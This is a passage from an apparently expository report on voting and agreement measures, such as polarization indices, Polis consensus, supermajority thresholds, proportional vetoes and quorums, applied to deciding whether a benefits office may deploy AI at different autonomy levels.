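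Correlation-based agreement is almost the same for two opposed camps as for random ballots. In the opposed camps, each person's ballot has a correlation of 1 with half the population and −1 with the other half, which averages to zero. Among random ballots, nearly every individual correlation is close to zero. The polarization column separates the two populations completely.

Another flaw of approval agreement is that it counts shared rejection as agreement. It therefore rises from 0 with two camps to 0.5 with four, when three-quarters of the people reject each camp's favourite options. The polarization index is designed to detect exactly two camps, so four camps with nothing in common score only 0.33. Faliszewski and colleagues acknowledge that such a population could also count as maximally polarized, and leave an index for it to future work.

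All of these indices need a survey with several questions. If people split evenly on a single yes/no question, each camp agrees perfectly within itself, so polarization is 1 whatever their reasons. The benefits office would also have to ask about particular features, such as appeals, waiting times and the use of personal data.

Strong polarization appears to be uncommon in real elections. Most of those that Faliszewski and colleagues examined had very low polarization and more diversity than agreement, though French presidential elections were relatively polarized.

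### Agreement across groups

A proposal has cross-group agreement when it has support within each of several groups that usually disagree, which is possible even in a polarized population. The best-known measure comes from Polis, an open-source platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The software places people who vote alike near each other on a two-dimensional map and divides the map into clusters, which the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes as subsets of participants who tend to agree with each other.

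For each statement, Polis then multiplies the shares of each group that agree with it. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* presents this product as a way to counter the "tyranny of the majority". Suppose 1,000 people belong to a group of 800 and a group of 200, and they vote on two proposals:

| | Support in the group of 800 | Support in the group of 200 | Overall support | Group product | Rule: two-thirds overall | Rule: half of each group |
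|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 | passes | fails |
| Proposal B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 | passes | passes |

Proposal A has more supporters, and both proposals pass under a two-thirds supermajority rule. Only the group product and the rule requiring support from half of each group reflect the fact that 180 of the 200 people in the smaller group reject proposal A.

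Polis adjusts each group's share by adding one to its "agree" votes and two to its total votes. This avoids dividing by zero and makes a group with no votes count as 50% in favour. The adjustment hardly changes the share in a group of 200, but in a group of four people who all disagree, it raises measured support from zero to one-sixth.

The product is useful for ranking statements by how widely they are shared, but it makes a poor threshold. It shrinks as the number of groups grows. Support of 70% in every group gives 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five. The product can also favour lopsided support. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with groups of 70 and 30 people, in which 60 people approve a statement. If 42 of them are in the larger group and 18 in the smaller one, support is 60% in both and the product is 0.36. If 30 are in each group,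 support is 43% in the larger group and 100% in the smaller one, and the product rises to 0.43, although most of the larger group does not approve.

Remesh, another deliberation platform, instead uses the lowest level of support in any group. That gives 0.60 for the even split and 0.43 for the uneven one, so the even split ranks higher. A rule requiring support from at least half of each group sets a threshold of 0.5 on this minimum.

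Blair and colleagues describe a family of averages that ranges from overall support to the minimum, depending on a parameter, *p*. Proposal A scores 74% at *p* = 1, 58% at *p* = 0, 35% at *p* = −1 and 10% at the minimum, where only the less favourable group counts. Proposal B scores 70% at every value of *p*. A city that uses such an average has to decide openly how much weight to give the less satisfied group.

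### How the groups are drawn

Suppose someone divides the same 1,000 people by age instead, and each age group contains the two opinion groups in the same proportions. Proposal A then has 74% support among both younger and older people. The product of the two support rates is 0.55, and the proposal passes the rule requiring support from half of each group, though nobody has changed their vote. The Computational Democracy Project warns that its measure can vary significantly with the groups chosen.

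Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. Polis can report only two to five groups, whatever the real number. Each update of the grouping starts from the previous results, so the final groups depend on the conversation's history as well as its votes, and nobody can reproduce the exported groups from the voting data. Gelauff advises organisers to run their own analysis after a conversation closes. This would be essential for an agreement condition, because otherwise an outside auditor could not check whether a proposal had passed.

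Participants may also see partial results while they are still voting, which can influence how they vote. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology*, observers have reasonably asked whether Polis surveys a population or develops consensus. An organiser who wants to encourage compromise may welcome this influence, but it makes the result less useful as an independent measurement.

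Organisers can avoid clustering by naming the groups in advance, as Remesh usually does. In one peacebuilding project, the groups were Israelis and Palestinians. Anyone can check the result, but the organisers must already know which divisions matter. A benefits office that separates claimants by age and language could miss a split between people who have appealed a decision and those who have not.

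Blair and colleagues suggest scoring each proposal across many divisions of the participants. Every other statement in the conversation divides them into those who approve it and those who do not, and the score averages how well the proposal does across these divisions. In one version, the score is proportional to the total disagreement between all pairs of people who approve the proposal, where two people's disagreement is the share of statements on which they vote differently. A proposal scores highly if many people support it and its supporters agree on little else. In tests on French election data and Polis comments, these scores were considerably more robust to missing votes than the Polis measure. They still depend on which statements are in the conversation, since ten near-identical statements about privacy would count as ten divisions.

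Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, takes another route and places raters on a continuous scale instead of in groups.

### Which option divides people

If a proposal fails, the office will want to know which part of it people are divided over. *On the Difficulty of Measuring Divisiveness of Proposals under Ranked Preferences* (Endriss, 2026) studies methods for selecting the most divisive options from a set of rankings. Endriss shows that one obvious method, selecting the option whose position varies most from ballot to ballot, can fail badly. In his example, two people both rank option *e* last out of five, so *e* is the least divisive. Adding 120 ballots, one for every possible order, should not favour any option, but the method then selects *e* as the most divisive.

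Endriss proves three impossibility results for rankings of three or more options. The choice between no AI, AI that needs sign-off, and AI that decides alone can illustrate each result.

In one case, everyone ranks sign-off first, but half rank no AI second and half rank deciding alone second. A method might sensibly both ignore any option that everyone ranks below some other option and refuse to single out an option that has the same position on every ballot. No method can do both, because ignoring the options ranked below sign-off leaves only sign-off, which every ballot ranks first.

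The other two results concern a population in which half rank no AI first, sign-off second and deciding alone third, while the other half rank them in reverse. Sign-off seems the least divisive option because everyone puts it in the middle, but one natural method rates all three as equally divisive. It moves one option to the top of every ballot and uses an index of disagreement for the whole population to measure how much remains, on the theory that moving a divisive option should remove a lot. The options tie because, whichever one moves, the two halves still rank the remaining two in opposite orders. No method based on such an index avoids this problem, provided the index treats all options alike.

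The last result needs no such index. It assumes that a method treats all people alike and all options alike, and never selects an option that holds the same position on every ballot unless all the ballots are identical. In this population, such a method must select both "no AI" and "deciding alone" and leave out "sign-off". But "sign-off" is next to "no AI" on every ballot. Endriss argues that a method should treat options that always appear side by side similarly, so if it selects one of them along with a more distant option, it should select the other too. The method would then also have to select "sign-off", which it must leave out under the earlier assumptions.

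Measuring divisiveness can still be useful despite these results. Endriss compares them to the classical impossibility theorems about voting, which did not stop people from voting, and suggests that his condition about neighbouring options may be too narrow. The results apply only to rankings, so what is possible with approval ballots remains an open question. An office that calls an option "the most divisive" should publish its method, because another reasonable method might have selected a different option.

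Anyone who makes deployment conditional on measured agreement would have to publish how much a small group of dissenters counts. *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation* (Colley, Grandi and colleagues, 2023) includes a parameter for this. In one example, ten people rank six options. Nine put option *b* first and one puts it last, while option *a* is second for five people and second to last for the other five. Option *b* has a divisiveness score of 1 and *a* has 0.49 if the size of the dissenting group is ignored, but if size counts fully, *a* is slightly more divisive, with 0.41 against 0.36.

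Strength of feeling raises a similar problem. In *Selecting the Most Conflicting Pair of Candidates*, Delemazure, Janeczko and colleagues (2024) look for the two options that cause the most conflict. They compare two pairs of options on which two voters disagree. In the first pair, the options are five places apart in one voter's ranking and one place apart in the other's. In the second, they are three places apart in both rankings. Adding the distances gives 6 for both pairs, but multiplying them gives 5 for the first and 9 for the second, so only multiplication treats the more evenly felt conflict as worse.

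### Costs and cut-offs

Comparing two options at a time is easy for respondents, but it cannot always detect polarization. In *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026) show why with three options. If all six possible rankings are equally common, people split evenly on every pair. The same is true if half the people hold one ranking and the other half hold its reverse. The two populations' answers differ only when people are asked to choose their favourite of all three. Each option then gets a third of the choices in the first population, but the option ranked in the middle gets none in the second. Ouaguenouni and colleagues also prove that for every *k*, some populations look identical in all questions about up to *k* options and differ only in questions about *k* + 1.

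Questions about larger sets of options require more people. The researchers calculate how many people are needed to estimate how often each option is the favourite in every possible set of three, if each person answers a question about one set. For every estimate to be within five percentage points with 95% confidence, their formula gives about 960 people for a menu of three options and about 230,000 for a menu of ten. Asking each person to rank the options reduces the number of people needed but takes each person longer. Short questions therefore suit an online platform with many visitors, and rankings suit a small panel willing to spend an hour. These calculations assume that people answer truthfully and without mistakes.

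Pairwise questions may still be enough for the benefits office. They work if the options lie on a known line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Levels of AI autonomy seem to fit, since they run from no AI, to AI that suggests decisions, to AI whose decisions an official signs off, to AI that decides alone. But a claimant who sees sign-off as a formality might prefer either a decision made by an official or an openly automatic one, and so rank both ends of the line above the middle. If many claimants think this way, relying on pairwise questions gives wrong results.

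Someone must decide how much measured agreement is enough. For *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) asked 86 people to rate proposed remedies for AI's harms to the news media from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers labelled a remedy "higher consensus" if the standard deviation of its ratings, a measure of their spread around the average, was 1.5 or less. They chose 1.5 because it was the average standard deviation in their data.

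This kind of cut-off compares remedies only with each other. If everyone became more divided about everything, the average would rise, and many remedies would still get the label. The label also doesn't require people to be on the same side. If half the raters choose 3 and half choose 5, they fall on opposite sides of the neutral midpoint, but the standard deviation is only about 1. With roughly 15 ratings per remedy, a standard deviation of 1.4 is also hardly distinguishable from one of 1.6. These problems matter little in the study, which used the labels to flag contentious ideas for policymakers and did not claim a representative sample, but a binding agreement condition would need a cut-off justified in advance.

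### Choosing an index

The best starting point for deciding whether a system may run at a given autonomy level is still the share of people who say yes, together with a minimum level of support in each of a few groups named in advance. Neither overall support nor support within a group can fall when someone switches from no to yes, but approval agreement can. If support for letting the system decide alone rises from 30% to 50%, the approval agreement index for that option drops from 0.4 to 0. The main difficulty with group minimums is sample size. A group that makes up 5% of claimants would supply about 50 of 1,000 random respondents, which leaves a margin of error of about 14 points, so the city would have to survey small groups more heavily.

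Diversity and polarization are more useful after a proposal has failed. If objections are diverse, the office can try to fix them one by one. If claimants are polarized, a change that wins over one camp may lose the other, so the two sides probably need to negotiate. The group product and the scores of Blair and colleagues can then help identify conditions that both camps might accept. This only requires ranking the conditions from best to worst, so the absolute size of the scores matters less.

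The office can use divisiveness measures to set the agenda for such talks. The weight given to small groups of dissenters should depend on what is at stake. If a few claimants could lose their income through wrongful rejections, the office has good reason to choose a setting that puts their objections at the top of the list. For the layout of a web form, it can reasonably focus on splits that involve many people.

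A city that repeats its survey every year should also track polarization, using the same questions and index each time. Support for sign-off could stay at 66% for years while the remaining third changes from scattered individuals into an organised bloc.

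## Where to set the threshold

The benefits office required 50% support for letting the AI suggest decisions, 60% for sign-off and 75% for letting it decide alone, but those numbers were made up. Social choice theory has arguments for requiring support from half the group, roughly two thirds or everyone, and each argument depends on what the group would lose by deciding wrongly.

### One half

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets a short list of conditions. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, state them as follows:

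- The rule gives a result, possibly a tie, for every combination of votes.
- Only the number of votes on each side matters, not who cast them.
- The rule treats both options alike, so if everyone switched sides, the result would switch too.
- If some people switch from no to yes and nobody switches the other way, the result cannot move towards no.
- After a tie, a single person's switch decides the result.

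Of the conditions in May's theorem, a 75% threshold for deployment breaks only the one requiring equal treatment of both options. If 60 of 100 claimants vote yes, the system stays off, and if everyone switched sides it would still stay off. The theorem therefore settles the choice of threshold only for people who think "deploy" and "do not deploy" deserve equal treatment.

In separate papers from 1969, Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor gave a more practical argument for simple majority. It concerns a person who does not know what proposals will come up and wants the group's decisions to match her own vote as often as possible. If she belongs to a group of three and everyone is equally likely to vote yes or no, a simple majority decision matches her vote unless both of the others disagree with her, so it matches 75% of the time. If a proposal needs all three votes, the decision always matches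 her vote when she votes no but only a quarter of the time when she votes yes, which averages 62.5%.

This argument treats getting a system one voted against and missing a system one voted for as equally disappointing. If the first is *w* times as bad as the second, total disappointment is smallest when the group deploys only if the share voting yes exceeds *w*/(1 + *w*). The threshold is two thirds if an unwanted system is twice as bad as a missed one, and 75% if it is three times as bad. An office that sets a 75% threshold can therefore ask whether an unwanted system really is three times as bad, which is easier to argue about than a percentage. The formula assumes that people on the same side feel about equally strongly.

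Votes can also be evidence about a fact, such as whether a system is safe. In the model that Goodin and List use, voters judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each is right 60% of the time and both answers start out equally likely, a lead of ten votes makes the majority 98% likely to be right. This holds whether the group has 12 members or 1,200, so a vote of 605 to 595 would meet a demanding standard of proof without a supermajority. But people who read the same article about a system tend to make the same mistake, so their votes aren't independent. Some votes also aren't estimates of a fact, such as that of a claimant who votes no because she wants a human being to hear her case.

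### Sixty-four percent

With three or more options, a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If designs differ in only one respect, such as the error rate, and people like a design less the further it is from their favourite, the median person's favourite beats every alternative. Once designs also differ in waiting time and use of personal data, often no design beats all the others. A city that let a simple majority replace the approved design could then keep replacing it forever.

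*Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which nothing can replace the mean voter's favourite if an alternative needs 64% support to replace the current design. Their 1988 paper gives the required majority as 1 − (*d*/(*d* + 1))^*d*, where *d* is the number of respects in which the options differ. That is 50% for one, 56% for two and 58% for three. The requirement stays below 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%, however large *d* becomes, so 64% is always enough under these conditions.

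The guarantee holds only under demanding conditions. People's preferences must have a regular structure, for example because everyone judges a design by how far it is from their own ideal. Those ideals must also cluster around a single centre and thin out gradually away from it. Suppose instead that claimants form three equal camps, which rank three designs A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each design loses to another by 67% to 33%, so a 64% rule doesn't prevent this cycle. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover divided populations like this one, where a city would most want it.

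*Sixty-Four Percent Majority Rule in Ducal Venice* (Coggins and Perali, 1998) reports that the procedure Venice developed in 1268 to elect its doge had a supermajority requirement consistent with the formula. In the last round, a candidate needed 25 of 41 votes, or 61%. But the 64% theorem concerns stability when people choose among many designs. A single yes/no question cannot produce a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the theorem gives no reason to require 64% support for deploying one particular system.

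### Everyone

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued for near-unanimity in an 1896 work on taxes. If a public project is worth more than it costs, the cost can be divided so that everybody is better off. A project that cannot win nearly everyone's consent under any division is therefore probably not worth doing. By the same reasoning, if an AI system saves the benefits office money, the office can spend part of it on faster appeals for claimants who lose out. If people still refuse, that suggests the savings don't cover the losses, unless someone is holding out for a larger payment.

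James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock turned this into a trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Raising the required share lowers the costs that decisions impose on outvoted people, since fewer people can be outvoted. It also raises the cost of reaching a decision, because more people have to be persuaded. The best threshold has the lowest total. With invented numbers:

| Required share | Cost to outvoted people | Cost of deciding | Total |
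|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| 67% | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| 75% | 15 | 12 | 27 |
| 90% | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Here 75% is best. If the harm to outvoted people doubled, 90% would be best, with a total of 40. A threshold of one half has no special status in this model, and unanimity is best only if deciding is easy or being outvoted is very harmful.

The model may not pick out a single threshold, as Nguyen (2024) argues in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*. The usual diagram has one cost curve that falls steeply and then levels off, and another that starts low and then climbs steeply. If both curves bend the other way, the total cost is lowest at one of the extremes, where either one person decides or everyone must agree. Nobody has measured these curves for an AI deployment, so the model is more useful for organising an argument than for calculating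 a threshold.

The table shows zero harm to outvoted people under unanimity. Rae's deeper objection was that this is true only if doing nothing harms no one. If a claimant waits eleven weeks for a decision because one person blocked a faster system, that person has harmed her too.

### The advantage of the status quo

Any threshold above one half favours whatever happens when the vote fails. If 60% of claimants want the AI and the threshold is 75%, the other 40% get their way, although "no AI" could not have reached 75% either. The political theorist Brian Barry thought a group without a good reason to favour one side should decide by simple majority.

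Goodin and List prove that a voting rule can have any two of these properties, but not all three: it lets minorities block decisions, it treats both options alike, and it yields a tie only when the votes are equal. For example, in a group of 100 where every unequal vote must produce a decision, if 26 people can block deployment, it takes at least 75 to block a refusal.

One option is to treat more results as ties. Goodin and List give the example of a mild drug. The state approves it if the evidence is 90% certain that it works, bans it if the evidence is 90% certain that it does more harm than good, and otherwise lets shops sell it without official approval. A city could likewise deploy a system fully at 60% support, remove it at 60% opposition and run a small pilot in between. But the pilot then becomes the default whenever opinion is divided, and the city must justify that choice too.

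Favouring the status quo makes most sense if deployment is hard to reverse. Suppose a system will bring either 10 units of benefit or 10 units of harm a year for ten years, and the city can find out which by waiting a year. If the city could switch off a harmful system after the first year, deploying immediately would be better than waiting if the probability of benefit exceeded 50%. If it could never switch the system off, that probability would have to exceed 91%. The example shows how much irreversibility can strengthen the case for caution, although these percentages are probabilities, not shares of votes.

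If the city learns nothing while it waits, the required probability drops back to 50% even for an irreversible system, because the city will face the same gamble next year with less time left to benefit. Much of what matters about a system becomes clear only in use, so a high threshold for full deployment works best alongside a lower one for a pilot that the city can end. Delay can also do permanent harm, for instance to a tenant who loses her flat while her application waits in a queue.

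A common defence of simple majority is also weaker when a decision can't be undone. Its defenders say that the losers can find new allies and overturn the decision later, whereas a supermajority rule locks them in. The chance to win a later vote does little to protect the losers if that vote can't reverse what was done.

If reversibility is the reason for the bias, the default should be the option that is easier to undo, which may not be the status quo. Goodin and List point out that a group can make any option the default. After five years of automated decisions, the AI is the status quo, and the benefits office may have let its experienced caseworkers go. Requiring 75% support to change anything would then protect the AI. A simple majority seems enough for a system that only suggests decisions and that the office can switch off in an afternoon.

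A group also needs a rule for choosing its threshold. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a rule self-stable if a group voting under it would not replace it with any other rule. Suppose the threshold is 60% and 65% of claimants prefer 75%. They have enough votes to change it, and the remaining 35% are then too few to change it back. Some groups have no self-stable rule, so a city should expect people who dislike a result to try to change the threshold next.

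### Vetoes in proportion to size

A supermajority requirement protects a minority only if that minority is large enough to block a proposal. Suppose a panel of eight has three tenants, three caseworkers and two disability advocates, and each group votes together. If a proposal needs five votes, any two groups can pass it, so both larger groups have reason to seek the advocates' support. If the panel raises the requirement to six to protect minorities, a proposal passes only when the tenants and caseworkers both support it. The two advocates can then neither help pass a proposal nor block one.

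In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed giving each group a veto in proportion to its size. As Ianovski and Kondratev (2020) explain in *Computing the proportional veto core*, a group of *k* people out of *n* can strike out ⌈*mk*/*n*⌉ − 1 of *m* options, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The group blocks an option if there is a set of other options that every member prefers to it, and the group has enough strikes to remove everything outside that set. The proportional veto core is the set of options that no group can block. Moulin proved that it always contains at least one option.

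Ianovski and Kondratev's opening example fits the benefits office. Suppose 60 claimants rank the AI deciding alone first, sign-off second and no AI third, while 40 rank sign-off first, no AI second and the AI deciding alone third. A majority vote selects the AI deciding alone. With proportional vetoes, each group can strike out one option. The 40 strike out the AI deciding alone, the 60 strike out no AI, and sign-off remains. Ianovski and Kondratev note that the right answer depends on the setting, because a president whom 60% oppose can hardly govern, but a peace settlement that 40% find intolerable is unlikely to stop the fighting.

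On a yes/no question, the proportional veto becomes simple majority rule, because a group needs more than half the votes to strike out an option. A minority can strike out an option only when there are more than two. With four options (no AI, AI that suggests, AI that needs sign-off and AI that decides alone), a group needs more than 25% of the votes to strike out one and more than 50% to strike out two.

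Whoever writes the menu can therefore weaken the veto. Suppose the office offers "no AI" and nine slightly different versions of the AI deciding alone. A group of 35% that rejects all nine can strike out only three. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) face this problem with AI-written statements, where the menu is practically endless. They measure a group's veto against the mix of statements a language model tends to produce. A group of 30% can block a statement if its members all prefer the same 70% of that mix to it. They stress that this is fair only if people broadly accept the mix.

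Chooi and colleagues also turn the veto into a score, the tolerance, which measures how much larger the preferred set would have to be before no group could block a statement. With a tolerance of 5 points, the 30% group would need to agree on more than 75% of the alternatives to block a statement, instead of more than 70%. A statement that survives with a lower tolerance is better common ground. In tests with simulated people, ordinary voting rules, including the one in the Habermas machine, an AI mediation tool, could select statements that needed a high tolerance.

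Approval ballots need a different version of the proportional veto principle. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) gives an example with four options, *a* to *d*, and three voters. One approves *b* and *c*, another *b* and *d*, and the third *c* and *d*. Converting these ballots into rankings by breaking ties arbitrarily can leave *a*, which nobody approved, as the only option in the proportional veto core.

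Their alternative gives more protection to groups whose members are more flexible, meaning that they approve a larger share of the options. If every member of a group approves at least a share *s* of the options, the best possible rule guarantees that a group larger than 1 − *s* of the voters never gets an option that all its members rejected. For people who approve half the options, that means any group larger than 50%. If the option with the most approvals wins, the guarantee covers only groups larger than 1/(1 + *s*), or 67% in this case. The drawback for an agreement condition is that principled objectors get the least protection. People who approve only "no AI" on a menu of four have a flexibility of 25%, so even the best rule protects them only if they make up more than 75% of voters.

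Sometimes people vote on a package, such as ten conditions that the office must meet before it may deploy. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) argues that when everyone must live with the whole package, keeping out what a group detests can matter more than including something it likes. The paper extends Moulin's idea so that a group can limit how many disliked items are included. If a package has room for two out of five conditions, a strict majority that ranks the same two above two others can block any package containing both of those others. A package that respects all such limits always exists, but checking whether a given package does so is computationally hard in general, which is a problem for auditors.

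### A mix that everyone accepts

Choo and colleagues keep unanimity but let the decision-maker split cases among several systems, and each party answers only "accept" or "reject" when offered a mix. In their three-party example from the start of the report, no single option satisfies everyone, but the mix of 25% A, 60% B and 15% C does:

- Person 1 needs 0.6 and gets 0.25 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.64.
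- Person 2 needs 0.7 and gets 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.60 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.725.
- Person 3 needs 0.3 and gets 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.60 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.32.

Other mixes work too. Since the shares add up to 100%, person 3's standard reduces to giving C at least 12.5% of cases, and person 1's to giving A at least as many cases as C. Person 2's standard limits how many cases can go to A and C instead of B. The mixes that all three people accept give B between 54% and 75% of cases, so they still have something to negotiate over.

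In the two-party example, one party values only A, the other values only B, and each has a standard of 0.6. Together they need 120% of the cases, so no mix of A and B can satisfy both. A third option that both valued at 0.6 or more would satisfy them.

The algorithm does not know anyone's values or standards. Its basic version works like this:

1. It proposes a mix that satisfies every limit it has learned so far.
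2. It offers the mix to the remaining parties, one after another.
3. When someone rejects it, the algorithm works out that person's exact limit. It offers mixes of an option the person accepts and one they reject, halving the range each time.
4. It adds this limit and starts again with a new mix.
5. It stops when everyone accepts or when no mix can satisfy all the limits.

If values and standards come in steps of 0.1 and there are three options, learning one person's limit takes at most 19 yes/no questions. Some rounding is necessary because, with unlimited precision, the only acceptable mix might be a single exact proportion, which a finite number of questions can't always find.

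Choo and colleagues prove bounds on the total number of questions for *n* people, *m* options and steps of size *ε*. Leaving out constant factors, they are:

| Method | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Learn everyone's limit | *nm* log(1/*ε*) |
| Basic algorithm, worst case | *n*² + *nm* log(1/*ε*) |
| Randomised algorithm, on average | *nm* log *n* + min(*n*, *m*³ log *n*) × *m* log(1/*ε*) |
| Minimum for any method, worst case | *n* − min(*n*, *m*) + (min(*n*, *m*) − 1) log(1/*ε*) |

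The basic algorithm can require more questions than finding everyone's limit would, because it may have to offer each new mix to almost everybody. It saves questions if a few strict people determine the result, especially if someone can guess who they are and ask them first. The randomised algorithm suits a short menu and a large population. It still checks its proposals with everyone, but the number of people whose exact limits it has to find grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

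If no mix exists, a group no larger than the number of options is enough to prove it. With three options, the office could point to three or fewer people whose standards conflict. Identifying them is much more useful than saying "we couldn't agree", but it also exposes them to pressure.

People probably don't judge mixes the way the model assumes. Choo and colleagues use standard expected utility theory, in which a person cares about the average value of a mix. Person 3 therefore accepts a mix that sends 85% of cases to A and B, even though they rate both at 0.2, below their standard of 0.3. A department that reviews thousands of cases might reason this way, but a claimant has only one case, and it goes to one system. Experiments going back to the economist Maurice Allais in the 1950s also show that people often prefer certainty more strongly than simple averaging allows. And someone who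 regards an option as discriminatory may find even a small share of it intolerable.

The office can guard against some of this by offering the final mix to everyone, including the people whose limits the algorithm inferred. That takes at most *n* extra questions. A finding that no mix exists is harder to check, because it rests entirely on inferred limits.

Settling for the mix of options that the most people accept does not make the calculation easier. Choo and colleagues prove that finding this mix is NP-hard even when everyone's values and standards are known, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The difficulty comes from having many options, and a computer can find the mix when there are only three or four.

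### Wrong answers

A unanimity requirement can easily fail even when everyone is satisfied. Suppose 100 satisfied parties each answer wrongly 1% of the time, because they misread the question or press the wrong button. The chance that all 100 say yes is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 1,000 parties, it is practically zero. Choo and colleagues leave such errors to future work.

Requiring 95 acceptances out of 100 would raise the chance of passing above 99.9%, but it would also let the office overrule five real objectors. Asking everyone who said no to confirm their answer keeps unanimity and raises the chance of passing to about 99%, but it gives a real objector two opportunities to say yes by mistake, so the chance of missing that objector rises from 1% to about 2%. For a dozen review teams, asking each objector for a reason would be better.

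### Sampling error at the threshold

Suppose the threshold is two thirds and a random poll of 1,000 people shows 68% support. The margin of error is about 2.9 points, so true support could plausibly be from 65% to 71%. If true support were exactly two thirds, nearly one poll in five would show 68% or more. A poll of this size would have to show a little over 69% to establish, at the usual 95% confidence level, that support exceeds two thirds. If the office expects a result of 68%, it needs to poll about 3,400 people to reach the same confidence level.

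The rule must therefore specify whether the poll result has to exceed the threshold or the poll has to establish that true support does. The second requirement is stricter and puts the burden of proof on the office, which seems right for a system that is hard to reverse. But under it, a system with 70% true support would fail about a quarter of the time in polls of 1,000 people.

Repeated polling makes a false alarm likely, even when true support stays above the threshold. If true support stays at 68% and the office checks whether each poll shows at least two thirds, each poll has an 18% chance of falling short. Over ten polls, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 87%. Separate thresholds for lowering and restoring autonomy can reduce how often the system's autonomy changes because of chance variation in the polls.

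The same percentage is also harder to reach in a larger group. Dixon and Holden (2009), in *Amending the Constitution*, show that the US Constitution's supermajority requirements for amendments became stricter in effect as the voting bodies grew. In a simplified example, if each voter independently has a 60% chance of voting yes, a panel of nine reaches two thirds about 48% of the time, a panel of 99 about 11% of the time, and a panel of 999 almost never, because the share voting yes in a large group is usually close to 60%. A city that moves a two-thirds rule from a small citizens' panel to a general vote therefore makes the rule stricter.

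### When opponents stay home

A quorum, the minimum number of participants for a vote to count, is meant to stop a handful of people from deciding for everyone, but it can also mean that voting against a proposal helps it pass. Suppose 1,000 people may vote, the quorum is 50%, and 450 vote in favour. If 100 opponents vote, turnout is 550 and the proposal wins with 82%. If they stay home, turnout is 450, which is below the quorum, and the proposal fails.

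Bachmann and colleagues list participation among the conditions a fair method should meet, meaning that taking part must never leave a person with a worse outcome than staying away. A turnout quorum violates this condition, and campaigners have exploited that. In July 2012 Romanians voted on whether to remove President Traian Băsescu, whom parliament had suspended. The result would count only if at least half of registered voters took part, and Băsescu and his party urged their supporters to stay home. Nearly nine in ten voters chose removal, but turnout was about 46%, so the Constitutional Court declared the referendum invalid and Băsescu returned to office.

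An approval quorum avoids this by counting only the votes in favour. If a proposal needs a majority of votes cast and yes votes from at least 40% of everyone eligible, the 450 supporters win whether or not the 100 opponents vote. Opponents therefore never gain by staying home instead of voting no. People who don't care still count against the proposal, so the office would have to base the percentage on realistic turnout. In Romania, the votes for removal came to about 40% of the electorate.

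## Whether measured agreement makes a deployment legitimate

With an index and a threshold, the benefits office can establish whether claimants have said yes. What that yes entitles it to do is another matter. The case for an agreement condition usually rests on an argument from consent:

1. Exposing people to serious risk, or to someone's power, requires their consent or at least a justification they can accept.
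2. A group can give this consent or acceptance by agreeing at a suitable threshold.
3. The measured figure tracks the group's agreement.
4. So a deployment becomes legitimate when the figure reaches the threshold, and not before.

The premises show at most that agreement is enough to make a deployment legitimate, so they do not support the words "and not before." To support them, the argument would also have to assume that nothing else could justify the deployment to the people it affects. Anyone who thinks an elected council could justify it will reject that assumption.

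### Acceptance and entitlement

The conclusion also depends on what "legitimate" means. A decider is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to decide for others, and in the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, if people believe it has that right. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) complain that research on automated decisions often treats people's belief that a decider has this right as if it were the right itself.

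People can be wrong in either direction about whether an institution or outcome is legitimate. Volkswagen was seen as an upstanding company until its misconduct became public. After the 2020 US presidential election, recounts and dozens of court rulings upheld Joe Biden's victory, yet most Republicans told pollsters that he had not won legitimately.

Good performance establishes neither. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, points out that social media gave far more people a chance to speak and organise, while the public increasingly asked why a handful of firms should set the rules. Even a perfectly benevolent AI, he argues, could face a legitimacy crisis. Stone and Mittelstadt make the normative point with the example of someone with an excellent investment record, who might manage a spendthrift friend's money much better than the friend does but has no right to take it over.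 In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar likewise requires that power be used for the right purposes, in the right way, and by the right people. A more accurate benefits system helps meet the first requirement and perhaps the second, but doesn't settle who may impose it.

The office's survey measures a third thing, support. A claimant may like the AI and still think the office had no right to introduce it, or dislike it but accept that the decision was the council's to make.

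### Risks nobody agreed to

Almost everything people do puts others at some risk. Endörfer's *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025) gives the examples of cars whose brakes may fail and appliances that may start a fire. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, observes that requiring the actual consent of everyone exposed to such risks would give each person a veto. Ordinary life would then stop, which philosophers call the paralysis problem. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff's 2011 survey of the literature centres on this problem and on the objection to the obvious alternative, which is to accept a risk whenever its total benefits exceed its total harms. Under that rule, a few people may suffer terribly for small gains to many.

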